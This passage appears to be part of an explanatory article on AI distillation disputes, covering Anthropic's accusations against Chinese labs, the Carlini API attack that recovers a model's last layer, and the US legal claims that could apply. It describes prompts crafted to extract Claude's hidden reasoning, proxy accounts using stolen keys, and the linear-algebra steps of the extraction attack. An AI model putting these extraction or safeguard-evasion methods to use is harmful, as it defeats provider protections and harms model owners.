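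Release dates also help tell the two apart, because a lab can't train on answers from a model that nobody outside the owner's company can use. If a lab's model closely matched an unreleased one, answer for answer, stolen weights would be the obvious explanation. Weight theft is easy to check for when a model's weights are published, and any company that suspected DeepSeek of copying its weights could compare them with those of V3 and R1. OpenAI, Anthropic and the American agencies have publicly accused DeepSeek of collecting answers, not of taking weights.

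### Cases near the boundary

Some copied outputs are ones the owner meant to keep secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find prompts that would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the prompts that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered hidden reasoning by another route, and that it is strengthening its defences against this. A reasoning trace is still only text that the lab has to train on, but the owner's steps to keep it secret matter in law.

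A lab that gets access through false accounts is still copying outputs. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's abilities without authorisation. Under this definition, it differs from legitimate distillation in scale, secrecy and permission, but the training technique is the same. Anthropic says that proxy services open accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. Using a stolen card or key is ordinary theft from the cardholder or customer. A lab that buys access from such a service may not know how the service got it.

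Anthropic's counts have also grown. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times its February figure for that company. The counts still come only from Anthropic's logs. The DeepSeek total may also include questions from DeepSeek's own users, since Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly passed some of their requests to Claude and collected the replies for training. Sokhansanj had suggested that the low February figure might mean DeepSeek was only doing what every AI company does. The July figure makes that harder to believe, although those exchanges came too late to help V4, which DeepSeek had released by the end of April.

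Some labs don't need an account to get a rival model's outputs. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through intermediaries, which recorded the conversations and sold them.

Using a rival's model for research help falls between taking its outputs and taking its developer's methods. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and work on the design of Alibaba's models. That could speed up Alibaba's research considerably, but Anthropic doesn't say that Claude revealed any of Anthropic's recipes or code.

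The nearest thing to stealing weights through an API is an attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers, *g*, into *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W g$$

where *W* is a table of *l* × *h* weights. *h* is usually much smaller than *l*. For a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, *h* is 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns. Once somebody has collected a little more than *h* lists, each new one is a combination of those already collected, which reveals *h*, the width of the model. The same calculation recovers *W* up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, and the researchers proved that nobody can recover it exactly from the scores alone.

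Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores, but Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct them using options that OpenAI and Google offered at the time. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that the same attack on a version of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000, but chose not to carry it out. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

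This attack does take weights, but only a small share of them. The last layer of that LLaMA model has 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, because those layers aren't linear. A rival would learn the model's width, which hints at its overall size, but would save nothing on training.

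### The law as it stands

No American court appears to have decided whether a company may train a competing model on another company's outputs, so lawyers argue from older cases. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee (2026) writes that the legal stakes depend on how the copier got access to the original model and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, since the main providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground". But a contract binds only its parties, as Guan notes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, so the claim may not reach a lab that bought transcripts from a reseller. A provider would also have to identify customers who used false names and collect damages from a company in China. Sarah Tishler, a commercial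 litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, said dealing with such conduct through an American court would be "very challenging".

A lawsuit between two legal research companies involves a similar promise. Practice Source's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* reports that Fastcase sued the Canadian company Alexi in Washington on 26 November 2025 for breach of contract, trade-secret misappropriation and trademark infringement. Fastcase says that a 2021 licence barred Alexi from using the licensed data to build a rival service. It wants the court to order the destruction of the trained data and model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. Alexi denies any breach. The dispute is over a licensed database rather than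 a model's outputs, but a company whose model was distilled without permission might well ask for the same remedy.

Trade secret law clearly covers stolen weights and copied code if the owner took reasonable care to protect them, but it is much harder to apply to a model's ordinary answers. The federal statute treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that distillation resembles reverse engineering because a competitor pays for access, studies how the product behaves and builds its own. The article also gives the opposing theory, that the secret is everything the model learned at a cost of billions of dollars, and that distillation is aimed at that secret.

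The opposing theory has some support in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, where a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of life insurance quotes that anyone could look up online. Sokhansanj considers the case the outer limit of the law because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code, and thinks a claim over distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to succeed.

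Hidden reasoning could change that. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic said distillers had obtained it. If Anthropic's records hold up in court, hidden reasoning is probably the best basis for a trade-secret claim, because Anthropic tried to keep it secret and the distillers had to get around its protections.

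The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant had not broken it by searching a licence-plate database in exchange for money, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers is in a similar position.

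A lab that returns under a false name after the provider cuts it off has a weaker defence. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who got past a state website's login by entering other people's details. Using a stolen API key looks very similar. Sokhansanj sees this law as a more promising route against mass distillation than trade secrets, because it targets the deception without restricting ordinary training on model outputs.

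**Copyright** is the weakest claim. It protects expression, not methods or ideas, and a distiller copies none of the teacher's software. The answers usually have no copyright in the United States because no person wrote them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also give customers ownership of the outputs, so the companies would have difficulty suing over copying them.

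In 2026 another federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had used material from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a competing research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. The ruling is of limited help to AI companies whose outputs are copied, because people wrote Westlaw's editorial summaries, which can have copyright, while Claude's answers generally can't.

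The EU's trade secrets directive also allows reverse engineering by letting people observe, study and test a product that is available to the public. As in the United States, it is unclear how far this covers someone who got access under a false name.

### Whether to call it theft

The quoted phrase in the headline of Ticong's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'* (2026) comes from Michael Kratsios of the White House. According to ASIS International, his April memo argued that copying lets foreign companies sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "nothing innovative" about extracting and copying American companies' innovations. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*,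 also calls the practice stealing and sees it as a continuation of 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

The word can mislead people about what happened. The Washington Examiner reported that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks, but the passage of the memo that Uren quotes describes proxy accounts and prompts designed to get past safeguards. Anthropic's definition uses "illicit" and "without authorization", which are more accurate.

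The word "theft" is partly apt, because the labs used deception to get the benefit of expensive work from companies that had refused to sell to them. But the American companies still have their models. They may lose sales and some of their lead. Sokhansanj objects that the idea of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a website's terms. Another worry is that treating distillation as trade-secret theft in criminal cases would spread to private lawsuits and eventually give AI companies rights over text that nobody at those companies wrote.

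Other critics point to the accusers' own conduct. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over claims that it had downloaded their works from pirate libraries. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, compares the accusation to a cat reporting another cat for fishing from the pier they share. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk, testifying in court about xAI and OpenAI's models, said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The practice is common enough that Microsoft promoted its MAI-Thinking-1 model as trained "with absolutely zero distillation", according to Gizmodo (2026).

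Chinese responses are blunter. The embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to Uren, and Fudan University described the American measures as technology controls "in the name of distillation". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute, of training on purchased Claude transcripts.

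The comparison with training on books partly supports the labs that copy outputs. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled, in a lawsuit writers had brought against Anthropic, that training Claude on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's legal trouble therefore came from how it got the books. By the same reasoning, a lab would be wrong to get a rival's outputs with stolen API keys or false identities, but not to train on them. However, the writers had no agreement with Anthropic, whereas anyone who opens a Claude account accepts a ban on using it to train competing models. A lab that signed up under its own name, paid its bill and trained on ordinary answers would have broken a contract, but it would be hard to call that theft.
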